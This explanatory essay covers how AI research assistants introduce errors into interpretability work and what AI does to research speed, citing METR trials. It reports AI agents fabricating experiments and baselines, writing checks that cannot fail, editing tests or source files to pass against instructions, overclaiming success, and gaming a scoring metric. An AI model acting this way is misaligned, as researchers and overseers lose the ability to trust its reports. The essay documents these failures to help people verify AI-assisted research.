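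Data leakage means that test examples, or close variants of them, also appear in the training data, so the test partly measures memory. An assistant can easily cause this when it builds a probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's activations. Suppose it has a language model write 500 true or false statements and four rewordings of each, then splits the 2,500 sentences at random into training and test sets. Nearly every test sentence will then have another version in the training set, so the probe can score well by recognising the statement, without finding anything the model uses to represent truth. The assistant should instead split the 500 original statements and keep each one's rewordings in the same set.

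Leakage can have a large effect on results. *Chasing Shadows* (2025) found it in 57 per cent of the papers it reviewed on language models and security. In the paper's controlled experiment, adding 20 per cent of the test set to the training data raised the F1 scores of models trained to spot vulnerable code by 0.08 to 0.11. Scores kept rising almost in proportion to the amount leaked.

A language model that does the research may also have memorized the answers from its training data. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 to explain the parts of known circuits. One was the circuit for indirect object identification (IOI), which GPT-2 Small uses to predict "Mary" after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". A well-known 2022 paper lists the circuit's attention heads, which are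 components that copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. When the team asked Claude about the circuit without letting it run any experiments, it listed the heads by number and described what they do.

The team could easily have missed that Claude recognised the task, because it did not mention this during the analysis, mostly avoided the paper's terminology, and gave imperfect answers. To find out how much Claude relied on memory, Haklay and colleagues mixed the experimental results with randomly shuffled ones. Accuracy hardly changed until the shuffled results made up more than 70 per cent of the mixture, and then it dropped sharply. So Claude was using the evidence, at least in part. But its steady performance at lower noise levels could mean either that it detected the pattern despite the noise or that it already knew the answer.

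### Experiments that exist only in the report

*Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk by Chenhao Tan of the University of Chicago, describes agents that claimed to have run ablation studies they never ran. Another agent "validated" a circuit by checking whether each component was on the agent's own list of components, a test that could never fail. Others claimed to have tested for causation but had used methods that cannot show it.

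How often this happens depends heavily on the agent. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) checked three agents' papers against the files the agents left behind. Numbers or claims did not match the files in 77 per cent of Kimi Code's papers, 31 per cent of Claude Code's and 5 per cent of Codex's. Kimi Code planned the most experiments, 13.2 per attempt on average, but could not finish them all, and it reported some baselines it had never run. *Beyond the Text* (2026) lists a related mismatch, in which a paper names a dataset but the code generates synthetic data or uses a small part of the real one.

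*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test in the physical sciences. Ten scientists, most of them from US national laboratories, proposed follow-ups to their own papers, and nine agents wrote 135 papers on 15 of these problems. GPT-6 Astra graded each paper against a list of integrity criteria, and 114 failed. The most common reasons were claims of work that was never done, mismatches between paper and code, and numbers that contradicted the logs. Eleven of GPT-6 Astra's own 15 papers passed, as did six of GPT-5.6 Sol's and four of Claude Opus 5.5's. None of the other six agents' papers passed.

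These figures make the papers look worse than they were, because failing one criterion was enough to fail the check. Opus 5.5's papers met 90.4 per cent of the criteria on average. The pass rate also depended on the judge. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) had Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the papers, and it passed twice as many as Astra had. Astra also graded its own papers, but both judges ranked the three groups of agents (OpenAI's, Anthropic's and the open-weight ones) in the same order.

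Alfaqeeh and colleagues also traced 256 numbers from 18 of the papers by hand. About four in five of the unsupported numbers appeared in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run. In one paper, a result given as 0.1000 matched 24 entries in the files, and the closest match was a configuration setting. Searching the files for a reported number is therefore a poor check, since it would have missed 87 to 95 per cent of the misattributed numbers. A better check is to ask the agent which run and file produced each number, then open the file.

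### Explanations that the evidence does not single out

An explanation can be wrong even when the code, data and report are all correct, because the evidence fits other explanations equally well. Nanda gives the example of RMU, a method for removing knowledge from a model. Its developers thought it worked by finding a meaningful steering vector. Later work found that the vector mattered because it was very large and broke the model, and that a random vector worked just as well.

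Agents also overlook evidence against their conclusions. In Bai and colleagues' study, one agent tested the IOI circuit, found that it kept −4.2 per cent of the model's performance, and wrote that this "strongly supports" the hypothesis. Another reported a circuit for recognising unanswerable questions, although removing it had only 0.73 times the effect of removing random components. Bai and colleagues suspect that agents sometimes report the conclusion they remember from published work.

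Automated explanations of features have the same problem on a larger scale. A sparse autoencoder can produce many thousands of features, so researchers have a language model describe each one from examples of text that activate it. In a LessWrong post, Parkhamchuk and Payne checked the first 50 descriptions that Delphi, a widely used tool for this, wrote for one layer of the small model Gemma 2 2B. They judged that 19 of them, or 38 per cent, failed:

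- Seven were too broad or too narrow.
- Seven described the text that activates the feature, when the feature seemed to be about which token comes next.
- Two were factually wrong. Delphi described one feature as responding to "short substrings" when it responded to tokens ending in "u".
- Three were unclear or far too long, including an 89-word list for a pattern that the two researchers described in 14 words.

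The last group is more badly written than wrong, so about 32 per cent of the descriptions were misleading in some way. The sample is small and comes from one model, and the two researchers chose the criteria themselves.

They then built an agent that could test its guesses. For a feature that seemed to respond to the word "video", the agent wrote sentences about music videos, which did not activate the feature, and concluded that it was about recorded evidence. Tests like this are the right way to check a guess, but the agent's average score on 27 features was 81.6 per cent, slightly below Delphi's 83.8. Human interpretability researchers with the same kinds of tools scored 67.6.

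The scoring method probably explains much of this. A language model reads the description and predicts which text activates the feature. This method favours short, simple descriptions. Delphi's "The phrase 'so far'" scored 97.5 per cent at picking out the right sentences, while the human version, which also covered "thus far" and "to date", scored 59 per cent. In one run the agent made 45 attempts at rewording its answer to gain two points and did no further investigation. Parkhamchuk and Payne think the features may also be part of the cause, since many have no single clear meaning, but they call their evidence for this weak.

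### Why matching the experts is a weak test

Researchers often test an interpretability agent by asking it to explain something experts have already explained. Haklay and colleagues did this with six circuits, using GPT-5 to match the agent's explanations to the published ones. Their agent appeared competitive, but they found several reasons to doubt the comparison.

The expert answer can be wrong or incomplete. A published analysis of the model Pythia-160M labels one attention head a "previous-token head", meaning it attends mainly to the token before the current one. When the agent's experiments did not consistently show this, Haklay and colleagues tested the head on 150 ordinary texts. The previous token got the most attention in only 42 per cent of cases. An agent that described this head accurately could lose marks for disagreeing with the label.

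A match also doesn't show how the agent reached its answer. Haklay and colleagues compared the agent, which averaged 14.2 tool calls per component, with a single request that gave Claude a fixed set of results and asked for an explanation. The two did about equally well, although only the agent could design experiments to test its ideas. Claude could recall the IOI circuit, and even where it showed no sign of knowing a paper, it could guess a plausible mechanism from the task alone.

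Haklay and colleagues propose a test that needs no expert answer. If two attention heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly change the model's predictions. The size of the change serves as the distance between the heads, and a good grouping puts nearby heads together. They measured this with the silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1. In five of the tasks, the experts' groupings scored between 0.02 and 0.21, random ones between −0.28 and −0.18, and the agent's averaged between −0.13 and 0.07, so the agent had found some real structure. But the test can only show that heads belong together, so someone still has to check the description of their job.

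### What each check catches

The table gives a rough guide to the checks that the guides recommend.

| Check | Silent bug | Leaked answers | Experiment never run | Unproven explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading raw data | If it shows in single examples | Copies and rewordings | If outputs are missing | Sometimes |
| Simple baselines | Occasionally | With random labels | No | Often |
| Official evaluations | In loading and formatting | No | No | No |
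| Tests written first | Only the kinds someone foresaw | Exact copies | Sometimes | No |
| Model explains its code | Misunderstood instructions | Sometimes | Unreliable | No |
| Fresh model as reviewer | Many, if it can run the code | If visible in the code | Often | Sometimes |
| Re-implementing by hand | Most | Only with a new split | Yes | No |

Nanda calls reading the data a fantastic use of time, especially while exploring. In the refusal experiment, the researcher should print a few prompts exactly as the model receives them, which may reveal stray markers in the middle of the text. She should also print how many examples went into each average, which would have shown that the agent stopped at 20. When she reads examples of a feature, a random sample is safer than the ten with the strongest activations. Parkhamchuk and Payne found that the strongest activations often look clean, while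 the weaker ones, which make up more than 98 per cent of the total, are much noisier.

Simple baselines are the best defence against a wrong explanation, if someone checks their results. A random vector would have revealed the problem with RMU. To test the truth probe, she can give each of the 500 statements a random label, give its rewordings the same label, and retrain the probe. If it predicts these labels better than chance on the test set, rewordings of the same statement are in both the training and test sets. A baseline won't reveal a bug that affects it and the method equally, such as the wrong chat format. Nanda also warns that people often tune their own method more carefully than the baseline, which makes the method look better than it is.

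His suggested check for the chat format is to run the model on a standard benchmark and compare the score with the official one. Because the format may lower performance only slightly, the benchmark has to be large enough to show the difference. If a model gets 70 per cent of questions right, the margin of error on 300 questions is

1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 300) ≈ 5 percentage points

so a bug that costs three points could easily go unnoticed. With 3,000 questions the margin falls to about 1.6 points. The comparison cannot test the code for the new experiment. It may also miss leakage, because a model that has memorised the benchmark will get a similar score in the researcher's own test.

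### Tests and explanations from the model that wrote the code

*Ten Simple Rules for AI-Assisted Coding in Science* (2025) recommends describing the tests to the assistant before asking for the code. For the happiness vector, a researcher could make up activations that are all 1 for the happy prompts and all 0 for the sad ones, so the code must return a vector of ones. This would catch a subtraction in the wrong order. The preprint warns that models often edit tests to make them pass, or supply placeholder data that satisfies them. Keeping the tests in a folder that the agent cannot change prevents it from editing them, but it could still supply placeholder data.

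Tests also miss errors that nobody thought to test for. An agent helping with simulation code for tritium, a form of hydrogen, left out a term for the tritium released as defects in a material heal, so the code overestimated how much stayed trapped. According to *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (2026), automated checks alone did not find the error. Finding it took adversarial human review and extensive testing. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) examined 1,030 attempts by agents to repair code and confirmed 170 silent failures. Neither tests nor review by a language model was enough to detect them.

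BlueDot Impact tells newcomers to have the model that wrote their code summarise it, and to keep asking questions until they are confident that the code does what they intended. This can catch a misunderstanding, for example if the summary mentions averaging over every token when the researcher wanted to leave out the first. But the summary may describe what the code was supposed to do rather than what it does. In The Transmitter's *AI-assisted coding*, a neuroscientist recalls asking Claude Code for a version of a brain-imaging tool that would run faster on his Mac's graphics processor. Claude claimed that the new program used the processor, but quick testing showed that it did not and was substantially slower than the original. After several hours of debugging, Claude concluded that the algorithm he had supplied would not work on that hardware.

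The confidence that BlueDot Impact asks for is therefore weak evidence in a case like this. The researcher can improve the method by asking the model for the exact line that performs each step, or by having it predict the output for a small input and then running the code on that input. Each check takes a minute, which suits a 30-hour project.

Rerunning the same agent gives less protection against errors than it seems to, because the agent can repeat its mistake. Mehta (2026), in *Confident and Wrong*, analysed 1,750 coding runs by four models on 50 software problems. A model often submitted plausible fixes in all five runs on a problem, and all five failed because of the same misreading. Such cases made up 68 per cent of failing runs for GPT-5 and 80 per cent for Llama 4, both 2025 models. These shares may be too high, because a faulty test would produce the same pattern.

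### A fresh model as reviewer

MechEvalAgent is the most thorough test of this check on interpretability work. Bai and colleagues gave it 30 projects: ten replications of published results by agents, ten answers to open questions by agents, and ten code repositories written by people. Separate agents, all running in Claude Code, used checklists to assess coherence (agreement between the plan, the code and the claims), reproducibility and generalisability. The replicating agent could not see the original report, so it could not copy the numbers. Three human experts used the same checklists, one per project.

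These problems were also common in human work. More than 90 per cent of all the projects had at least one reproducibility failure, and 80 per cent had at least one coherence failure. The most common coherence failure was a missing test of statistical significance. Many of the reproducibility failures were only crashes, which are easy to notice.

The experts found 87 failures, and MechEvalAgent found 67 of them, or 77 per cent. It also reported 51 that the experts had missed. That last number is probably somewhat inflated, because the team ran every evaluation three times and counted any failure that appeared in at least one run. An expert took 2.2 hours per project on average, while MechEvalAgent took less than 30 minutes on the agents' projects. The experts rated MechEvalAgent's judgements above 4.7 out of 5, but they were co-authors of the paper.

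The reviewer needs to be able to run the code. With the complete set-up, MechEvalAgent agreed with the experts on more than 80 per cent of checklist items. When it could read only the report, or could read the code but not run it, agreement fell to about 45 per cent on average, partly because it reported too many failures. A researcher who pastes a finished draft into a new chat is also giving the model only the report.

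People and agents missed different things. The agent noticed the 20-example shortcut, and the experts did not. The experts noticed that another agent had reported an effect of +0.13 as if it held for a whole task, though the number came from translation alone. In a third project, the experts criticised an agent for switching models without justification, but the code showed that it switched only when the first model failed to load.

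In early runs, MechEvalAgent sometimes edited the source files to justify a pass, even though its instructions forbade this. It also sometimes changed code that it was supposed to copy exactly. Bai and colleagues restricted its access to the files and tracked every change with version control. A researcher can get much the same protection by giving the reviewer a separate copy of the project.

A reviewer can also work inside an agent's own run. Kirgis and colleagues found five cases in which a subagent had invented or misrepresented results. The main agent had instructions to double-check subagents' work and caught all five before the final draft. Instructions alone are not always enough. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) describes an agent that claimed success on all eight of its tasks, none of which passed verification. Its claims matched the verified results only after its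 developer built in checks that the agent had to pass.

A simple program can be more trustworthy than a model for checking numbers in a report. Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote one that compares the words around a number in the paper with the labels on matching numbers in the result files. It repeats the comparison with up to ten slightly different values and certifies the number only if the real value fits better than all of them. Human annotators agreed with 78 of its 85 certifications. Given the same evidence as the annotators, Claude Opus 5.5 recognised more of the correct numbers but also accepted about three times as many misattributed ones. The program certified only about a quarter of the numbers it evaluated, and most of the rest were also correct, so an uncertified number needs a human check and is not a sign of misconduct.

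### Re-implementing the key experiments

Rewriting the key experiments by hand, as Nanda advises, catches most silent bugs, because a person is unlikely to make the same mistake as the model. It works best if the researcher starts from the experiment's description without looking at the model's code. If she copies the old data loader to save time, she also copies its bugs. Rewriting also reveals when an experiment never ran, since she has to run it herself.

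Reimplementing the experiment does not protect a researcher from a wrong explanation, which she will probably still believe after getting the same numbers twice. It also misses leaked answers if she reuses the old data split. Her own misconceptions can carry over too, so if she doesn't know that two models use different chat formats, she may write the same bug herself.

An agent can do some of this work with less human effort. A second agent exposed the difference between 0.66 and 0.72 by implementing the experiment without seeing the first agent's report. But if both agents run on the same model, they may misread the instructions in the same way, as Mehta's results suggest. It makes sense to have a fresh agent re-implement everything that will appear in the paper, and to write implementations by hand only for the two or three results that the argument depends on.

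### How small error rates add up

Even a careful assistant will leave some errors in a whole paper. If each of *n* results has a chance *p* of containing a silent bug, and the bugs are independent, then

chance of at least one bug = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With 20 results and an assumed *p* of 5 per cent, the chance of at least one bug is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent. A check that catches four in five bugs lowers *p* to 1 per cent and this chance to about 18 per cent. The next table repeats the calculation for other assumed rates.

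| Chance of a bug in each result | At least one bug in 20, no check | At least one, after the check |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18% | 4% |
| 5% | 64% | 18% |
| 10% | 88% | 33% |

Nobody has measured the error rate for short interpretability scripts. In *SWE-bench Science* (2026), which tests agents on engineering tasks in scientific software, Claude Opus 5 made the fewest scientific errors, 58 across 119 tasks. Those repairs are much harder than writing a 50-line notebook, so an error rate of 5 per cent may be reasonable for simple scripts and too optimistic for complicated ones. Catching four in five errors is close to MechEvalAgent's 77 per cent, although that figure covers all kinds of failure and counts only those the experts found.

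A second check helps less if it misses the same bugs as the first. If two independent checks each catch four in five bugs, there is a 4 per cent chance that at least one bug remains in the 20 results. If the second check catches only half of the bugs the first missed, the chance is about 10 per cent. This is a good reason to combine different methods, such as having an agent rerun the code and a person read the data.

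Bugs are not really independent either. If all 20 results use one data loader with a 5 per cent chance of a bug, there is only a 5 per cent chance of an error, but it would make all 20 results wrong. Researchers should therefore check shared code more carefully than any single plot, and do so before running the other experiments.

An average error rate also doesn't show which results the bugs affect. Nanda warns that an exciting result is more likely to be false than an ordinary one. Suppose, using invented rates, that 5 of 100 experiments contain a bug, and that half of the buggy experiments and 5 per cent of the 95 sound ones produce a striking result. Then about 2.5 striking results come from bugs and 4.75 are real, so roughly a third are false. The same check that catches four in five bugs would reduce this to about one in ten. Whatever the actual rates, false results are more common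 among the striking ones whenever a bug is more likely than a sound experiment to produce a surprise. A researcher who has time to rewrite only one experiment by hand should therefore choose the one she is most excited about.

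## How much faster does research become?

A researcher has to subtract the time she spends checking an assistant's work from the time it saves her. The guides rarely do this subtraction, and most report only that work with language models feels much faster. Since 2025 other groups have tried to measure the speedup, which is the time a task takes without AI tools divided by the time it takes with them. A speedup of 2 halves the time, and anything below 1 means that the tools slowed the work down. Most of the measurements are of software developers, and the measured speedups tend to be smaller than the developers' own guesses.

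### What people say about their own speedup

Nanda makes the most concrete claim in the guides. In September 2025, he wrote that his MATS scholars from about March 2025 had improved on the group from about September 2024, and he credited better models with a good part of the improvement.

The scholars were different people the second time, and Nanda had more practice as a mentor. The programme may also have had better applicants, and newcomers had more tutorials to learn from. In a small group, two or three strong scholars can also change a mentor's impression. Nanda was judging the quality of the work, not how long it took, so his remark can't be used to estimate a speedup even if he is right about the cause.

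Nanda's explanation fits something else he told Wiblin: language models are quite bad at expert-level performance but pretty good at junior-level performance, which lowers the barrier to entering a field. Someone in her first months of interpretability has a lot to gain from such tools, while Nanda might gain much less on the parts of the work he knows best.

No published survey appears to have asked alignment researchers how much AI speeds up their own work. The closest is a survey of 349 technical workers, including 71 researchers and 129 academics and PhD students, that METR (2026) ran between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI tools. METR also asked in three different ways how much more valuable the work had become, and the median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times. It trusts the value questions more, since a researcher might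 use AI to build an interactive dashboard that would have taken far longer by hand but might not matter much to her project.

There are good reasons to discount even the lower figures. Only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed replied, and many of the other respondents came from its staff's own networks. METR also examined the seven people who claimed a gain of ten times or more on at least two of the value questions. The resulting work was public for two of them, and METR was confident that both had overstated the gain.

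METR's own staff, the group in the survey closest to a sample of safety researchers, reported the smallest gains in value. METR suggests four possible explanations. Its staff know from earlier METR studies that people overestimate these gains, so they may have corrected for this, or corrected too much. They may also do different work from the other respondents, or be less able to switch to tasks where AI helps a lot. METR leans weakly towards the first explanation. If one of the last two is right, other safety researchers may also gain less than software engineers.

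In a separate post, METR (2026) looked more closely at seven of these staff members, collecting 5,305 of their Claude Code transcripts from January 2026. METR had GPT-5 estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the successful work without AI, and measured the time each person actually spent by counting the ten-minute windows in which they typed at least one message. The resulting speedups ranged from about 1.5x to 13x.

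The post calls these numbers a soft upper bound. In most of the 34 cases where a person also estimated how long the work would take without AI, GPT-5's estimate was longer. The numbers also include work that people did only because AI made it easy. Such work made up about 47 per cent of one staff member's estimated hours in a sample of eight pull requests (proposed changes to a shared codebase). The person with the highest speedup ran more than two agents at a time on average, while the others mostly ran one. When several staff members estimated their own speedup at the end of a day, all their estimates were lower than those based on the transcripts.

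### METR's randomised trials

Self-reports like these don't show whether people can tell how much time they have saved. METR tested this between February and June 2025. According to the study's abstract, reprinted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, 16 experienced developers worked through 246 tasks in mature open-source projects they had worked on for five years on average. METR randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI tools. When AI was allowed, most developers used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

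The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20 per cent. The tasks actually took 19 per cent longer with AI, a speedup factor of 0.84. Outside experts were further off than the developers. Economists had predicted a 39 per cent cut, and machine-learning researchers a 38 per cent cut.

The result applies to people who know their code extremely well and hold it to high standards. A commenter on Language Log argued that senior developers recognise and reject poor code, so they go through more rounds with the assistant. METR checked 20 features of the set-up that might have caused the slowdown. It could not entirely rule out that the experiment itself caused it, but thought this unlikely to be the main explanation.

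The scholars Nanda saw improve were working at about the same time, probably with similar tools. The two observations are compatible because the people needed different help. An assistant can tell a scholar writing 50 lines how to use an unfamiliar library, but a maintainer changing a project she has known for five years already knows most of what it could tell her.

The gap between belief and measurement is harder to explain away. Developers who had just finished the tasks misjudged AI's effect on their speed by about 40 percentage points and got its direction wrong. In the 2026 survey, the median respondent recalled that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, in the middle of the period when METR was measuring a slowdown. Those were different people answering a question about value, so they may have been right, but the trial found that people's memories of being faster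 with AI were unreliable.

METR began a follow-up in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks in 143 codebases. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial. METR (2026) published the results in February 2026:

| Developers | Time with AI allowed | Confidence interval | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, all 16 | 19% longer | 2% longer to 39% longer | 0.84 |
| Late 2025, 10 returning | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer | 1.22 |
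| Late 2025, 47 new | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer | 1.04 |

Both later intervals include zero effect. METR thinks developers were probably faster by then, but calls its data an unreliable signal, mostly because of who took part and which tasks they submitted.

Participants had to do about half of their tasks without AI, and more developers than before declined to take part. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably led more of them to decline. Of those who took part, 30 to 50 per cent said they had withheld some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One described avoiding any issue that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it, so tasks with this tenfold speedup were missing from the data. One developer completed none of the tasks for which METR had ruled out AI.

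Agents caused a different problem, because a developer who starts an agent and works on something else until it finishes can't easily say how long the first task took. Some developers also said that the quality of their finished work, or how many tests and how much documentation they wrote, depended on whether they had AI. Overall, METR considers its estimates a likely lower bound, but it adds that selection seems to have affected only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits how far off the estimates can be.

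METR's latest design doesn't ask anyone to work without AI. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gave every participant eight hours of active human time to make the same fine-tuning script run faster, and randomly assigned each person either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Because there was only one task, nobody could hold any back. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight, a speedup of 1.8.

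Of the trials, this one comes closest to empirical research, but 1.8 is the speedup of one model over another. The pilot has no group without AI, so the speedup of either model over unaided work is unknown. The task also has an automatic score, the script's running time, and agents do best on work with a score to improve. METR published the pilot as a research note, which gets less review than its full studies.

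### More code and not much more software

Code written faster can also pile up afterward. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses records of 300 million work events from 718 firms, including code changes, project tickets and calendar entries. Firms adopted AI tools at different times, so the two economists could compare adopters with firms that had not yet adopted them.

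According to TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code*, developers produced 30 per cent more lines of code and 23 per cent more pull requests, but Chen and Stratton found no statistically significant rise in finished software. The delay was in code review, where the average time to review and merge a pull request rose from about 7 days to 10.5. Colleagues had more code to read, and a larger share of the changes needed revision.

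Demirer, Musolff and Yang reached a similar conclusion about developers who use AI tools. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* reports that coding activity rose by up to 180 per cent, but software releases rose by only 30 per cent.

Lines of code are especially likely to overstate the speedup. Anthropic states that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, with Claude writing much of it. It calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because the count doesn't measure quality. Language models also write longer code than a person would for the same job, for example in error handling.

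### Why faster coding gives a smaller overall speedup

An individual researcher has the same problem on a smaller scale, because coding is only part of her work. Let *p* be the share of her time that coding took before she used AI, *k* the speedup on the coding, and *c* the time she now spends on extra checks, as a fraction of the original total. Then

overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*k* + *c*)

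Suppose the happiness vector experiment takes five hours by hand (the times here are invented). Writing code takes two of those hours, and reading the prompts, scoring texts and thinking about the plots takes the other three, so *p* is 0.4. An assistant that makes the coding three times as fast cuts the two hours to 40 minutes. The experiment now takes 3 hours and 40 minutes, an overall speedup of 1.36. If the researcher spends another half hour printing tokens and testing the hook, *c* is 0.1 and the speedup falls to 1.2.

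She loses time overall if the checks and repairs take more than the 80 minutes the assistant saved her. Something like this may have happened in METR's first trial. If the whole of each task counts as coding, *p* is 1, and the measured result means that 1/*k* + *c* was 1.19. If AI had halved coding time, the developers would have had to spend 69 per cent of the original time on prompting, waiting, reading and repairing.

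The table gives the overall speedup for other values.

| Coding's share of the time (*p*) | *k* = 3, no extra checks | *k* = 3, *c* = 0.1 | *k* = 10, no extra checks | *k* = 10, *c* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.15 | 1.03 | 1.22 | 1.09 |
| 0.4 | 1.36 | 1.20 | 1.56 | 1.35 |
| 0.7 | 1.88 | 1.58 | 2.70 | 2.13 |

A better model mostly raises *k*, which has quickly diminishing returns. With *p* at 0.4, even instant coding would make research only 1.67 times as fast. The share *p* matters more, and it varied widely between people in the 2022 survey of alignment researchers.

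The formula covers the researcher's own hours but not the time a computer takes to run the experiment, which faster coding doesn't shorten. With one of Perez's overnight runs, a researcher who finishes the code by 11 a.m. instead of 4 p.m. still gets the result the next morning. She gains only if she has a second experiment ready to launch or other useful work to do that afternoon.

### The share of time before and after

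It is easy to put the wrong number into the formula. METR's post on transcripts gives the example of a researcher who spends four hours coding with Claude Code and four hours in meetings. If the coding is four times as fast, the post puts her overall speedup at 2.5. With *k* at 4, the formula gives only 1.6 if *p* is 0.5, the share of her day she spends coding with AI. The correct *p* is 0.8, because without AI the coding would take 16 hours out of 20.

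Both are correct. The four hours in the example are hours with AI already in use. The same work by hand would have taken 16 hours of coding and four of meetings, so *p* was really 0.8. For a share *q* that someone measures while using AI, the calculation is

overall speedup = (1 − *q*) + *qk*

*LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory* (Cunningham, 2026) treats this as a standard economics problem, in which people change what they buy after a price falls. Coding now takes less time, so researchers do more of it.

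The two calculations therefore measure different things. METR (2026) distinguishes the speedup on old tasks (those a person would do in a day without AI), the speedup on new tasks (those she chooses once she has it), and the gain in the value of her work. Suppose a researcher works 40 hours a week and used to spend 16 of them coding. If AI makes her coding three times as fast (*k* = 3), her old week's work takes 29 hours and 20 minutes. Suppose she spends the saved time on dashboards that would have taken 32 hours by hand. She still codes for 16 hours a week, so coding takes up 40 per cent of her time both before and after. But the speedup is 1.36 on her old tasks and 1.8 on her new ones, since her new week's work would have taken 72 hours without AI.

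The value of her week has probably grown by some amount in between. She could have spent the spare time on more of her old work, so she presumably thinks the dashboards are at least as useful. But she never thought them worth 32 hours when she had to write them by hand. *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) uses the term "Cadillac tasks" for the extreme cases, where the speedup on new tasks greatly exceeds the gain in value. Most people who say that AI makes them three times as fast are probably thinking of new tasks. Epoch AI makes the same point about estimates of how long people would have taken to write code that AI wrote, since nobody would have spent that long on some of it.

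### The pace of a whole laboratory

The difference between personal and overall speedup is largest at Anthropic, where METR spent 11 weeks from August to October 2026 studying how much AI was accelerating research. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, employees who used the company's most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Anthropic's benchmark scores had been rising since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

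The figure of 12 comes from informal polls on Slack. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considers the polls very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and because a gain for one person does not speed up the whole company equally. An engineer who finishes early may still have to wait for computing power or a colleague's decision. In an earlier review of one of Anthropic's risk reports, METR (2026) made similar objections to a staff survey, citing the survey's size, how it framed the questions, and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers.

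The figure of 1.9 is also uncertain. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included. METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI. Readers can't check the reasoning closely because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of the conclusions but wrote that it is "hard to say exactly how much" AI speeds up the company's research, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

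Even so, the estimates have been rising. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic had estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, six weeks before METR's report. Anthropic's figure for Haiku 5.5 was about 1.7, and METR's was higher mainly because it included unreleased models. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. So the 2025 trial, which found a slowdown, is too old to show that AI can't be speeding up research much.

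This still measures capabilities research. The benchmarks use well-defined tasks with easily checked answers, and METR warns that they may exaggerate the real improvement. Nobody has published a comparable estimate for alignment research, which has no agreed score to track over time. These figures are consistent with Demski's worry about safety work falling behind, but they don't test it.

### Do these results apply to short research scripts?

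Almost nobody in these studies writes the kind of code the guides discuss. Some of the differences should make the speedup larger for a researcher in de-risk mode. Her 50-line notebook has no house style and no long history that the assistant can't see. Nobody reviews it before she uses it, so she avoids the queue that Chen and Stratton found in firms. If she is new to the library, she also lacks the knowledge that made METR's first group of developers so hard to help. A *k* of 3 or more seems believable for the coding alone in work like this, even though METR's trials found nothing close to it.

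Other differences have the opposite effect. The assistant may know only an outdated version of an interpretability library. More importantly, the notebook exists to produce a number, and the researcher has to check that number before she believes it. Checking takes about as long whether she or the assistant wrote the script, and may take longer if she has never read it. This makes *c* larger relative to such a small piece of code.

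Coding may also be a modest part of the project. Researchers explore partly by running experiments and partly by studying plots. If faster coding lets a researcher test a guess in two minutes instead of thinking about it for an hour, the formula understates her gain, because it assumes she does the same work as before. If faster coding gives her 30 plots that she doesn't have time to look at, the formula overstates her gain. Nobody has measured which is more common.

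METR's finding about self-assessment probably carries over to research better than its speedups do. The developers misjudged their time on tasks of an hour or two, in projects they knew well, where they could tell when a task was done. A researcher exploring an open question has less to go on, because she doesn't know how long the same exploration would have taken without AI, and an afternoon with 30 new plots feels productive even if she learned nothing from them.

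She could copy METR's method and toss a coin before each task to decide whether to use AI, but she would learn little. METR's interval was 37 percentage points wide with 246 tasks, and would be roughly three times as wide with 25. Keeping a log for a week is more practical. If she records how many hours she spends writing code, checking it, and doing everything else, she will have a decent estimate of *q* and of the time checking takes. She will still have to guess *k*, but she can use the log to see how much the guess matters. If she finds that she now spends four hours a week on code, she has little to gain from a faster assistant and would do better to look at how she spends the other 36.

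## What should a newcomer still learn to do by hand?

The speedup figures are mostly for people who already know how to do the work. A newcomer who has an agent write a probe may save two hours, but she would have spent them learning how probes go wrong. The guides disagree about how much this matters, and their advice on what beginners should practise has changed a lot since 2024.

### What implementation speed used to involve

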